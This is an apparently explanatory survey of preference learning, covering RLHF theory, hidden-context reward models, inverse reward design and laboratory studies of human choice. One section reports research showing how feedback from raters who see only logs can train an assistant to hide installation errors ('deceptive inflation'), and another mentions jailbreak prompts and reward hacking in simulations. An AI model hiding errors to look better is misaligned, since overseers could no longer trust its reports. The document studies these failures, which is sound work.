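Suppose raters compare replies A and B 10,000 times and prefer A in 73 per cent of cases. Reply C appears only once, against B, and wins. C's true reward is 1 lower than B's, so it had a 27 per cent chance of winning. Fitting rewards to these comparisons gives C the highest reward allowed, because that makes its single win most likely. A *greedy* policy, which treats the fitted rewards as correct, will then always choose C, even after another 10,000 comparisons between A and B.

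A *pessimistic* policy avoids this mistake. For each policy, the learner computes the lowest value that is plausible given the data, then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. Here it picks A. Zhu and colleagues prove that in one problem with four options, the greedy policy's average loss is at least 0.1 however large the number of comparisons n is, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

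The pessimistic guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The chosen policy is very probably worth at least its lowest plausible value.
2. That value is at least as high as the best policy's lowest plausible value, or the learner would have chosen the best policy instead.
3. The loss is therefore at most the difference between the best policy's true value and its lowest plausible value.

A pessimistic learner only needs data that cover what the best policy does, while a greedy learner needs good estimates for every option, because overestimating even one can lead it to choose badly. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic one's worst-case performance by more than a constant factor.

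In RLHF, developers usually rely on a penalty instead. It grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from a reference policy, which is normally the model before RLHF. The best policy under this penalty gives reply y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(η · r(y)),

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that greedy learning then has a guarantee after all. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can raise or lower a reply's probability by at most a factor of exp(η). With η at 1, a reply that the reference policy gives one time in 1,000 can rise to at most 2.7 times in 1,000, so overestimating it does little damage. The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best penalised score grows only as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in the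 standard problem without a penalty.

With η at 10, however, the same limit is a factor of about 22,000. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), greedy methods achieve the faster rate only if the data cover every policy or if the bound includes a factor exponential in η. Pessimistic methods need neither condition. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a single-decision problem in which greedy learning fails despite the penalty, although the learner observes rewards directly instead of comparisons.

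*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that even with a KL penalty, the amount of data needed must grow in proportion to how poorly the data cover the best policy. Some other penalties remove this dependence.

### Raters who differ in ways the model cannot see

All these guarantees assume a single true reward function. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when ratings depend on *hidden context*. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as her identity or the instructions she received.

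They prove that the standard fit then ranks options by *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof is short when the reward model can give each option any score and raters compare all pairs equally often. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each option equals the observed one. The predicted rate rises with the option's reward, so rewards and average win rates put the options in the same order.

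Suppose an assistant can give a brief, a detailed or an exhaustive reply. Sixty per cent of raters like brief best, then detailed, then exhaustive. The other 40 per cent like detailed best, then exhaustive, then brief.

| Reply | Against brief | Against detailed | Against exhaustive | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
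| Exhaustive | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The fitted model ranks the detailed reply first and predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer it to the brief one, but only 40 per cent do. If the developers had left out the exhaustive reply, which nobody ranks first, the model would have ranked the brief reply first.

This result is not obviously bad, since no rater ranks the detailed reply last. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say that Borda count favours broad acceptability, and note the classic criticism that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones.

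The fit can also go wrong because it ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off and gain 0.1 if the chatbot leaves the grant out and talks about something else, while the other 20 per cent gain 1 from hearing about it. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 on average and leaving it out is worth 0.08, but if users always pick the response they prefer, the chatbot learns to leave it out.

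Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited samples. The standard fit does recover that order if the hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every option. That assumption may be reasonable for careless mistakes, but not for the students.

Their remedy is to learn a distribution of rewards for each option instead of a single number. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that a beats b is

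Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution signals that hidden context matters for that option, and it stays wide with unlimited data.

They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Hidden context was easy to detect, because the text explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. They then gave the reward models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply in 25 per cent of pairs. A distributional model that scored each reply by the bottom of its reward distribution did so in 13 per cent, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 for the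 standard model. They did not train chatbots on these reward models.

Scoring a response by the low end of its score distribution works against jailbreaks because disagreement about those responses is a warning sign. The same method could penalize a response that mentions the Pell Grant, since students disagree about that too.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

If a noisily rational person sees everything, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every trajectory up to an added constant, which is enough to find the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where she sees only part of each trajectory, such as a log file. She forms a belief about what happened and compares the trajectories by their expected reward under that belief. Standard fitting assumes that she saw everything, so it learns how good each trajectory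 *looks* to her, and training then optimises that.

In one example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4, a visible failure −2, and a hidden failure −4 because it is harder to repair. Skipping the installation is worth 0. An empty log could mean that the assistant skipped the installation, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. The rater gives the second possibility a probability of only 0.1, so she values an empty log at −0.4.

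| What the assistant does | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.8 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.4 |

Her feedback therefore trains the assistant to hide errors. It would train the assistant to show them if her suspicion were above 0.5.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on a long, detailed log, which the rater dislikes. Suppose a silent success is worth 4 and a success with the long log is worth 3. If the rater thinks an empty log means success only half the time, an empty log looks worth 2 to her, and the assistant learns to produce the long log.

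Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, and neither definition requires the machine to intend anything. They prove that when a given trajectory always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. A policy's apparent value is its true value, plus the rater's average overestimate, minus her average underestimate. If the trained policy appears better but is really worse, she must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

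The result depends on the rater not knowing the policy. If she knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average. In the assistance games of Emmons and colleagues, by contrast, a person who knows the assistant's policy can benefit when the assistant hides information.

Designers could instead model what the rater believes when she sees each log. Even with a perfect model of her beliefs, some ambiguity may remain. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so her feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases. A reward function that gives a very high value to success with errors suppressed fits all her choices, and a machine that learned it would keep hiding errors. No such ambiguity remains in the example with the long log.

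Fitting with the correct beliefs produced the best policy in three of four small simulated tests, and standard fitting did so in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. They prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the rewards. This result is better than those for a wrong discount factor, but designers would still have to find out what each rater believes.

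### A machine that serves several people

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends assistance games to N people, each with her own reward function, and has the robot maximise the sum of their rewards. Even if everyone is honest, the robot can leave one person worse off than she would be without it. Each person also has a reason to be dishonest, because she gains by steering the robot towards her own goal.

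Two theorems limit what any design can achieve here. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, whatever those rankings are. He proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers a to b, the group ranking puts a above b.
- The group's order of a and b depends only on how each person orders those two.
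- No single person's ranking always decides.

Borda count fails the second condition, so the exhaustive reply could decide between the other two. Adding up utilities avoids Arrow's theorem, but it needs more than rankings. Someone also has to decide how to compare one person's utility with another's.

Allan Gibbard proved two theorems about honesty in group decisions. A decision procedure is *straightforward* if each person has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. In 1973, Gibbard proved that a straightforward procedure without randomness must either have at most two possible outcomes or let one person decide. In 1978, he proved that a straightforward procedure with randomness must be a lottery over procedures that each either have at most two possible outcomes or are controlled by one person. Fickinger and colleagues apply the 1978 result to robots that learn from several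 people's demonstrations.

In the example of the three replies, raters who like the brief reply best can make it win by falsely saying they prefer the exhaustive reply to the detailed one. If slightly more than a fifth of all raters do this, the detailed reply's average win rate falls below 60 per cent and the brief reply wins.

Demonstrations are just as easy to manipulate. A common form of IRL matches the average features of everyone's behaviour. Suppose a robot sets an office to the average of two demonstrated temperatures. If one person honestly demonstrates 18 degrees, a colleague who wants 22 can get it by demonstrating 26. Fickinger and colleagues show that a person can compute the best false demonstration in polynomial time, so computational difficulty does not prevent manipulation.

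They propose making the demonstration itself matter to the person giving it. The colleague would exaggerate less if she had to work at 26 degrees while demonstrating. Every procedure becomes straightforward when rewards are whole numbers no greater than M and people weigh the reward from their own demonstration more than M times as heavily as the reward from the robot's later behaviour. A smaller weight still helps. In a vote with three voters and three options, the share of cases open to manipulation falls from one third to one ninth when the vote itself matters as much as the outcome. But the approach works best when people do much of the work themselves, which limits how much the robot can do for them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a weaker requirement that allows raters a limited incentive to misreport.

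### Other ways to combine preferences

Some researchers keep the reward model and try to make it satisfy basic conditions from voting theory. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the standard fit can violate even Arrow's first condition, unanimity. Every rater may prefer a to b while the fitted model scores b higher. The same weights have to explain all the comparisons, so the fit may get one unanimous pair wrong in order to explain many others better. Borda count itself always ranks a above b in this case. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm for such models that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the standard fit.

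*Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy without using a reward model. The aim is the highest possible win rate in head-to-head comparisons against whichever rival policy does best against it. In the earlier example, the resulting policy always gives the brief reply, which beats both others. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, the policy randomises among the three.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the two methods by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best possible average utility and the one a method achieves. The paper assumes that each user follows the Bradley-Terry model with her own utilities between 0 and 1. Her mistakes are then useful because they reveal how much she cares. In the Pell Grant example with β at 5, well-off students pick their favourite only 62 per cent of the time and the others 99 per cent,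 so mentioning the grant narrowly wins. With β at 10, the well-off students choose more consistently, and mentioning the grant loses 42 to 58. The average utility is then 0.08 instead of 0.2, a ratio of 2.5.

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, and Nash learning achieves this bound. Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most a constant multiple of β². With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β, or be unbounded if the two replies in a pair are not drawn independently. Nash learning's distortion stays at about β/2 even with a KL limit.

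With only one comparison per person, developers cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions on how preferences depend on features, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences vary across the population. Developers could then optimise whichever measure of collective welfare they chose.

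## Simulations of inverse reward design

Unlike a rater comparing two replies, a designer who writes a reward function by hand has to spell out what she wants, and she may leave something important out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot treat the written objective, or proxy reward, as evidence about the intended one, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. If she tested the robot only on grass and dirt paths, the proxy is good evidence of how she values those terrains but no evidence of how she values lava.

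### From a proxy to a belief about the true reward

The method assumes that the designer is noisily rational. She is more likely to write a proxy if it produces behaviour in the training environment that scores well on her true reward. If r* is the true reward function, r̃ the proxy and M the training environment, then

P(r̃ | r*, M) = exp(β · V(r̃, r*)) / Z(r*).

V(r̃, r*) is the true reward that a robot can expect to earn in M by optimising the proxy, and β measures how good the designer is at writing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true reward:

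P(r* | r̃, M) ∝ P(r̃ | r*, M) · P(r*).

This is the written-objective case of reward-rational choice, so the numbers in the proxy matter only through the behaviour they produce in M.

The difficult part is Z(r*), which adds up exp(β · V) over every proxy the designer could have written. Without it, a reward function that gave every route a high score would look probable whatever she wrote. But there may be infinitely many possible proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out what behaviour it produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations:

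- *Sampling.* The robot draws a limited number of random proxies, plans with each, and adds up only those terms.
- *Imaginary demonstrations.* The robot works out how it would behave in M under the proxy, pretends that a person demonstrated this behaviour β times, and runs IRL on the demonstrations. The more it trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it imagines.

### A designer who never thought of lava

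Suppose a designer tests her robot on a map with two routes to the target, one over six cells of dirt and the other over four cells of grass. A dirt cell is worth −1. The robot considers two possible values for a grass cell, −3 and −1, and three for a lava cell, −10, 0 and +10, and initially treats all combinations as equally likely. The designer writes a proxy that sends the robot over the dirt and, because she never thought about lava, gives lava a value of 0. For simplicity, let β be 1 and suppose the only other proxy she could have written sends the robot over the grass.

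If grass is worth −3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12, so she would write the dirt proxy 99.8 per cent of the time. If grass is worth −1, the grass route is worth −4 and she would write the dirt proxy only 12 per cent of the time. The robot's belief that grass is worth −3 therefore rises from 50 to 89 per cent. Its belief about lava does not change, because the training map has no lava and she would be equally likely to write the proxy whatever lava is worth.

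The robot then works on a new map, where the direct route crosses three cells of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses seven cells of dirt.

| True value of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −7 |
| 0 | −3 | −7 |
| +10 | +7 | −7 |
| Average | −3 | −7 |
| Worst case | −13 | −7 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally drives through the lava. A robot that does the inference correctly and maximises its expected reward also drives through it, because the possible values of lava average out to zero. Only a *risk-averse* planner, which here picks the route with the best worst case, takes the detour. The inference leaves the robot with no knowledge of lava's value, but that ignorance alone doesn't make the robot avoid lava. A more pessimistic prior would also lead the robot to take the detour. If the lowest possible value of lava were −40, the direct route would be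 worth −13 on average, and the robot would avoid it even without risk aversion.

Risk aversion without the inference is no better, because a robot that started with the same wide range of possible values for every terrain and learned nothing from the proxy would have as much reason to avoid dirt as lava.

Worst-case planning also depends on where the zero is set. Adding a constant to one reward function never changes the behaviour it favours, but it can change which function gives the worst case. If the robot measures everything relative to the direct route, that route is always worth 0, while the detour is worth +6, −4 or −14. The detour now has the lower worst case, so the robot drives through the lava. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the zero at the average features the robot would have met in training, though they suspect that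 the best choice varies with the situation. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately for each step than for the whole route. They attribute this to the robot's limited sample of reward functions. If the robot judges whole routes, a single function has to capture the worst case for every kind of terrain at once.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. There were four versions.

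| Version | What the robot senses | The proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | Random weights |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree in training; in the test, lava looks like the target to one and like grass to the other | Random weights |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain | A linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain |
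| Classifier | The same numbers, sorted into dirt, grass or target | +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass |

The last two versions were more realistic because the robot had no indicator for lava. The measure was the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and the baseline was a robot that optimised the proxy literally.

The robot that combined the inference with worst-case planning entered lava less often than the literal one in the side-effects and reward-hacking versions, and the pattern was much the same with raw observations. The classifier version was much harder for every method. A classifier that has never seen lava must give it one of the labels it was trained on, and if it labels even one lava cell as the target, the literal robot's reward favours going there. The inference was also harder because the labels are no longer a linear function of the observations.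 The paper shows all these rates in a bar chart without exact figures, so they are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the size of the gain.

The chart also cannot separate the effect of the inference from that of the risk aversion, because the literal robot has neither. Counting lava cells also leaves out a drawback of risk aversion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold. In the example above, the robot gives up 14 points if lava turns out to be worth +10. They expected asking the designer follow-up questions to be a better use of the robot's uncertainty.

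### Asking the designer to choose between proxies

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) develops this idea and gives the example of Alice, who is adjusting a program that buys her flights. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first proxy reward counts only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover. When she adds a penalty for layovers, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she stops adjusting it. She has forgotten to penalize overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one, and the next time it buys a cheap overnight flight.

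The program could not have learned what Alice thinks of overnight flights from inverse reward design, because her final proxy shows only that the $7 flight was the best available. To learn more, the program has to ask about options that are not the best. It can offer her two proxies, one that would pick an $8 daytime flight and one that would pick a $6 overnight flight. She prefers the $7 flight to both, but she chooses the proxy that picks the $8 flight, which reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. A single choice from five proxies has five possible outcomes, whereas repeated choices between pairs can reveal which of the 120 possible rankings of all five is hers. Small questions also make Z easy to compute, since the sum covers only the proxies in the question.

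The robot chooses the question with the largest expected information gain,

H[answer] − E[H[answer | r*]],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is how unsure the robot is about what she will answer. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew her true reward, and subtracting it rules out questions that she would answer more or less at random.

In the simulations, each robot learned in one training environment and was tested in 100 others. One task was to choose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, the robot moved around a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. In a test with 10,000 candidate reward functions, small random questions led to lower regret than the original method after as few as five answers, although the robot learned more from larger questions at the start. Choosing the questions by information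 gain reduced regret further. All these robots planned with the average of their belief, without risk aversion, so the improvement came entirely from better inference.

The questions solve Alice's problem but not the lava problem. If a feature never appears in the training environment, no comparison there can reveal its value. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore has the robot keep asking questions as it meets new sets of environments, and adds risk-averse planning. A blog post on the project, *risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, compares a risk-averse planner with an ordinary one that has the same belief, which the Lavaland experiments did not do. While the robot was still uncertain, the risk-averse planner earned less reward, but the value of its routes varied less across the reward functions the robot considered possible. When new features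 kept appearing, this variance was about half that of the ordinary planner. Both planners became optimal at the same time, once the robot had found the true reward, so risk aversion reduced reward only temporarily in these tests. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on how bad the unfamiliar terrain could be.

### When the designer is wrong about the machine

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) studies designers who know what they want but are wrong about what the robot will do, unlike Alice, who forgot one of her own preferences. In the paper's example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the designer has confused them. She rewards the robot for pressing the switch she thinks is safe, and it ends up in the unsafe state. A reward for pressing the other switch would work, but she would reject it as a mistake.

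Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that sometimes no single reward function produces the desired behaviour in both the environment the designer imagines and the real one. They conclude that this rules out inverse reward design, which looks for one reward function that fits both. But the example relies on rewarding the press itself. A reward for arriving in the safe state would be right whichever switch led there. The theorem shows that such conflicts can exist, but it doesn't establish how common they are when designers can reward outcomes.

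Their alternative is to infer which states the designer expects the robot to reach or avoid. This approach assumes that the robot knows what she believes about the environment.

1. The robot finds every policy that would be optimal under her reward function if her beliefs were true.
2. A state that none of these policies visits may be one she wants to avoid. A state that all of them visit may be one she wants the robot to reach.
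3. The robot looks for a policy in the real environment that avoids all the states of the one kind and reaches all those of the other. If it can't find one, it asks her about the states that cause the conflict.

On five kinds of grid, ranging from 3 by 3 to 12 by 12, the method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and always took less than four minutes. It violated none of the designer's expectations, as its design guarantees when the robot knows her beliefs exactly and she answers every question correctly. A version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. But this version skipped the Bayesian inference and assigned a high reward to every state she might want the robot to reach and a negative one to every state she might want it to avoid, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original form of inverse reward design.

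### From simulated designers to real ones

In simulations by Mindermann and colleagues, the designer answered questions according to the noisily rational formula with β at 0.5, and the robot interpreted her answers with the same formula and β. Her true reward also came from the set the robot was considering. Success under these conditions shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. In Lavaland, the researchers drew the proxies for the first two versions at random, so those results can't show whether designers write proxies the way the formula assumes.

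One experiment broke the assumption that the true reward is among those the robot considers. Mindermann and colleagues gave the designer a true reward that depended on combinations of features, while the robot considered only weighted sums of single features. The robot became confident but still had high regret. When it could consider the more complicated rewards, it learned well, even though it asked only about simple ones. A robot's confidence therefore doesn't show that the true reward is in the set it considers, and risk-averse planning helps little when the robot is confidently wrong. Lavaland has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would come close to the true reward. They also assumed that a designer's mistakes are independent of one another, and left systematic biases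 and studies of real people to later work.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) ran such a study in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Participants recruited online used sliders to set the weights in a reward function, either one function for five environments at once or a separate function for each. The researchers treated each separate function as evidence about a single true reward, multiplied the probabilities from the formula above, and planned with the average reward under the resulting belief. Thirty people designed rewards for a grid, and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a vase, a table and a person's head and torso. Across the two tasks, designing separate rewards took 51 per cent less time on average, and the resulting plans had 70 per cent less regret in new environments.

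The grid study also provides the best evidence that the inference helps on its own. Ratner and colleagues applied it to the single reward functions that people had written for all five environments, and regret was lower than when those functions were used literally, again with no aversion to risk. Designing a reward function separately for each environment still led to lower regret. In a follow-up with 80 people, the advantage of separate design was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five features, and largely disappeared when each contained two or all five. Another follow-up found that regret was lower in environments where few reward functions produced the right route. These environments were harder to design for, but a successful design revealed more about the true reward.

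These participants made real mistakes, and the inference still worked. But they saw the route they were supposed to produce and had a slider for each feature the researchers had chosen, so they had no chance to forget a feature such as lava. The study supports the inference on proxies that people write, but does not show whether it protects against forgetting a feature, the oversight that motivated the method.

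Designers now leave some reward design to language models. *AED* (2025), a paper on finding weaknesses in self-driving software, describes a system called Eureka in which a language model reads an environment's source code, writes a reward function as a program, and revises it according to test results. Those results come from a simpler reward that a person wrote, so if that person left something out, the revisions may never correct it. To apply inverse reward design to such a program, a robot would need a model of the language model's mistakes as well as the person's.

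## Laboratory studies of how people choose

Ratner and colleagues used the noisily rational formula to interpret the proxies even when their participants were real people. Psychologists and economists have tested that formula and alternatives to it on much simpler decisions, such as choosing between two gambles, or between a payment today and a larger one next month.

### What the noisily rational rule gets right

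People do choose noisily. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered students and National Guardsmen the same small bets. As the prize went up, the chance that a person accepted rose gradually, as the formula predicts, instead of jumping from never to always.

The formula also implies that each option has a single value, whatever other options are available. The ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(β(r(a) − r(b))), which doesn't depend on any other option. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus otherwise. If the bus company adds an otherwise identical blue bus, the formula predicts that she will drive only a third of the time, although nothing about driving has changed.

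The decoy effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982, is harder to reconcile with the formula. When they added a third option that was clearly worse than only one of the original two, more people chose the option that was clearly better than it. Under the formula, a new option can only reduce how often people choose the others. Later experiments found the effect mainly when people compared numbers, and it often disappeared with pictures or real products.

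### Risk

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the answers of 95 people to two hypothetical questions about money.

| | Smaller prize | Larger prize |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 3,000 for certain (80% chose this) | 80% chance of 4,000 (20%) |
| Second question | 25% chance of 3,000 (35%) | 20% chance of 4,000 (65%) |

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, an option's value is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The second question divides every chance in the first by four, so the same option must have the higher expected utility in both. A noisily rational person would lean the same way both times, whatever her utility function, but most people switched. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 questions with about 4,000 people in 19 countries and found broadly the same patterns, though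 often weaker.

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, *prospect theory*, changes both the utilities and the probabilities. People judge an outcome x as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually what they have now, and value it as

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

The number λ measures *loss aversion*, the extra weight that losses carry. People also replace each probability p with a decision weight,

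w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

and the value of a simple gamble is the sum of w(p) · v(x) over its outcomes. In 1992, from a study of only 25 graduate students, Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88, λ at 2.25 and c at 0.61 for gains.

With these numbers, an 80 per cent chance has a weight of 0.61, so moving from certainty to 80 per cent loses 39 per cent of the weight. Moving from 25 to 20 per cent loses only about 10 per cent, which explains the switch between the two questions. Small chances get too much weight: a 1 per cent chance has a weight of 0.055, and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 is as attractive as about 37 for certain, although it pays 10 on average.

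Now offer the same person an even chance of winning 110 or losing 100. Leaving out the decision weights, which barely change the result, the bet is worth

0.5 × 110^0.88 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100^0.88 = 31.3 − 64.7 = −33.4.

She refuses, although the bet pays 5 on average, and she would go on refusing until the prize reached about 251.

An observer who assumes that she is risk-neutral, caring only about the average payout, has to explain the refusal some other way. Suppose he considers only two possible goals, wanting more money and wanting less, and assumes noisily rational choice with β at 0.1. He expects her to refuse 38 per cent of the time if she wants more money and 62 per cent of the time if she wants less. If he starts 99 per cent sure that she wants more, ten refusals leave him 60 per cent sure that she wants less. Random errors would tend to cancel out over ten bets, but loss aversion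 pushes every choice in the same direction. If the observer also considered a dislike of gambling, he would probably conclude that this was her reason, and then keep her from buying lottery tickets that she would gladly buy.

### Time

With a constant discount factor, a one-day delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion whether it starts today or in 30 days. Anyone who prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow should therefore also prefer 100 in 30 days to 110 in 31 days.

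Under *hyperbolic discounting*, as in Skalse and Abate's gym example, the weight on a payment t days away is 1/(1 + kt) instead. With k at 0.15 per day, the person reverses her choice:

| When the 100 arrives | Present value of 100 | Present value of 110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 95.7 |
| In 30 days | 18.2 | 19.5 |

If she signs up for the 110 a month ahead, she will want to switch to the 100 once it is about three days away. Most adults discount money much less steeply than this, and at a k of 0.01 she would always wait for the 110.

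In an experiment published in 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked employees in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week. When the day came, they offered the choice again, and many people who had picked fruit switched to something less healthy. The evidence that people give special weight to the present is weaker for choices about money. People may take a payment today because they doubt that a later one will arrive. When James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger made early and late payments equally reliable in a 2012 study, they found little sign of the effect. Later experiments that used tedious work instead of money did find it.

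### Wording and context

Prospect theory does not specify the reference point, and a change of wording can move it. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. Of 152 people, 72 per cent preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. Another 155 people chose between the same programmes, described by the number of deaths. Only 22 per cent accepted 400 certain deaths, and the rest preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die. Some of this difference may arise because readers can take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. A 2014 replication across 36 samples found the effect at roughly half its original size.

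The method of asking also matters. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) paired bets like these two:

- a 99 per cent chance of winning $4, otherwise losing $1
- a 33 per cent chance of winning $16, otherwise losing $2

In one experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in a series of pairs, each made up of a safer bet and a riskier one with almost the same average payout. Separately, they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Whenever 127 of the students chose the safer bet, they also put a higher price on the riskier one. A machine that learned from these students' choices would rank the bets in those pairs in the opposite order from one that learned from their prices.

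An irrelevant number can affect how much people offer to pay. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) had students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers before bidding on goods such as wine, chocolates and a keyboard. Students with high digits bid between 57 and 107 per cent more than students with low ones. This is the *anchoring* effect, and Armstrong and Mindermann think a sensible planner should describe its quirks. Later replications found much smaller effects. In the original study, the students' relative valuations were orderly, and they bid more for a better wine than for a cheaper one.

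Many psychologists conclude that people *construct* such preferences when asked, instead of recalling a value they already hold. If so, there may be no single reward function behind the answers for a machine to recover. The experiments support this view best for unfamiliar judgements, such as setting the selling price of a bet. They do not show that people lack settled preferences about keeping their home or their health.

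### Limited thinking

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people have neither the time nor the computing power to find the best option, a condition he called *bounded rationality*. In his account they *satisfice*, meaning they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. A house-hunter who satisfices may never see the best house, and an observer can infer from her purchase only that the house met her standard.

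*Resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, turns Simon's idea into an optimisation problem. Among the mental procedures h that a person could carry out, it picks the one that maximises

E[reward from using h] − cost(h),

where the cost covers time and effort. Many apparent biases then look like a good use of scarce computation.

Suppose one of two options is worth 1 more than the other. Each brief thought points to the better option with probability 0.7, and the person follows the majority of her thoughts. One thought makes her right 70 per cent of the time, and three make her right 78 per cent of the time. If each thought takes time worth 0.05, two more thoughts take time worth 0.10 and gain only 0.084, so she does best to stop after one, with a 30 per cent error rate. If the difference between the options is 10, she does best to have 15 thoughts,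 and her error rate falls to 5 per cent. Under the noisily rational formula, a β that matched her errors in the small decision would predict an error in only about one in 5,000 of the large ones. In this example, her β depends on how hard the problem is and how much her time is worth, so it is not a fixed trait.

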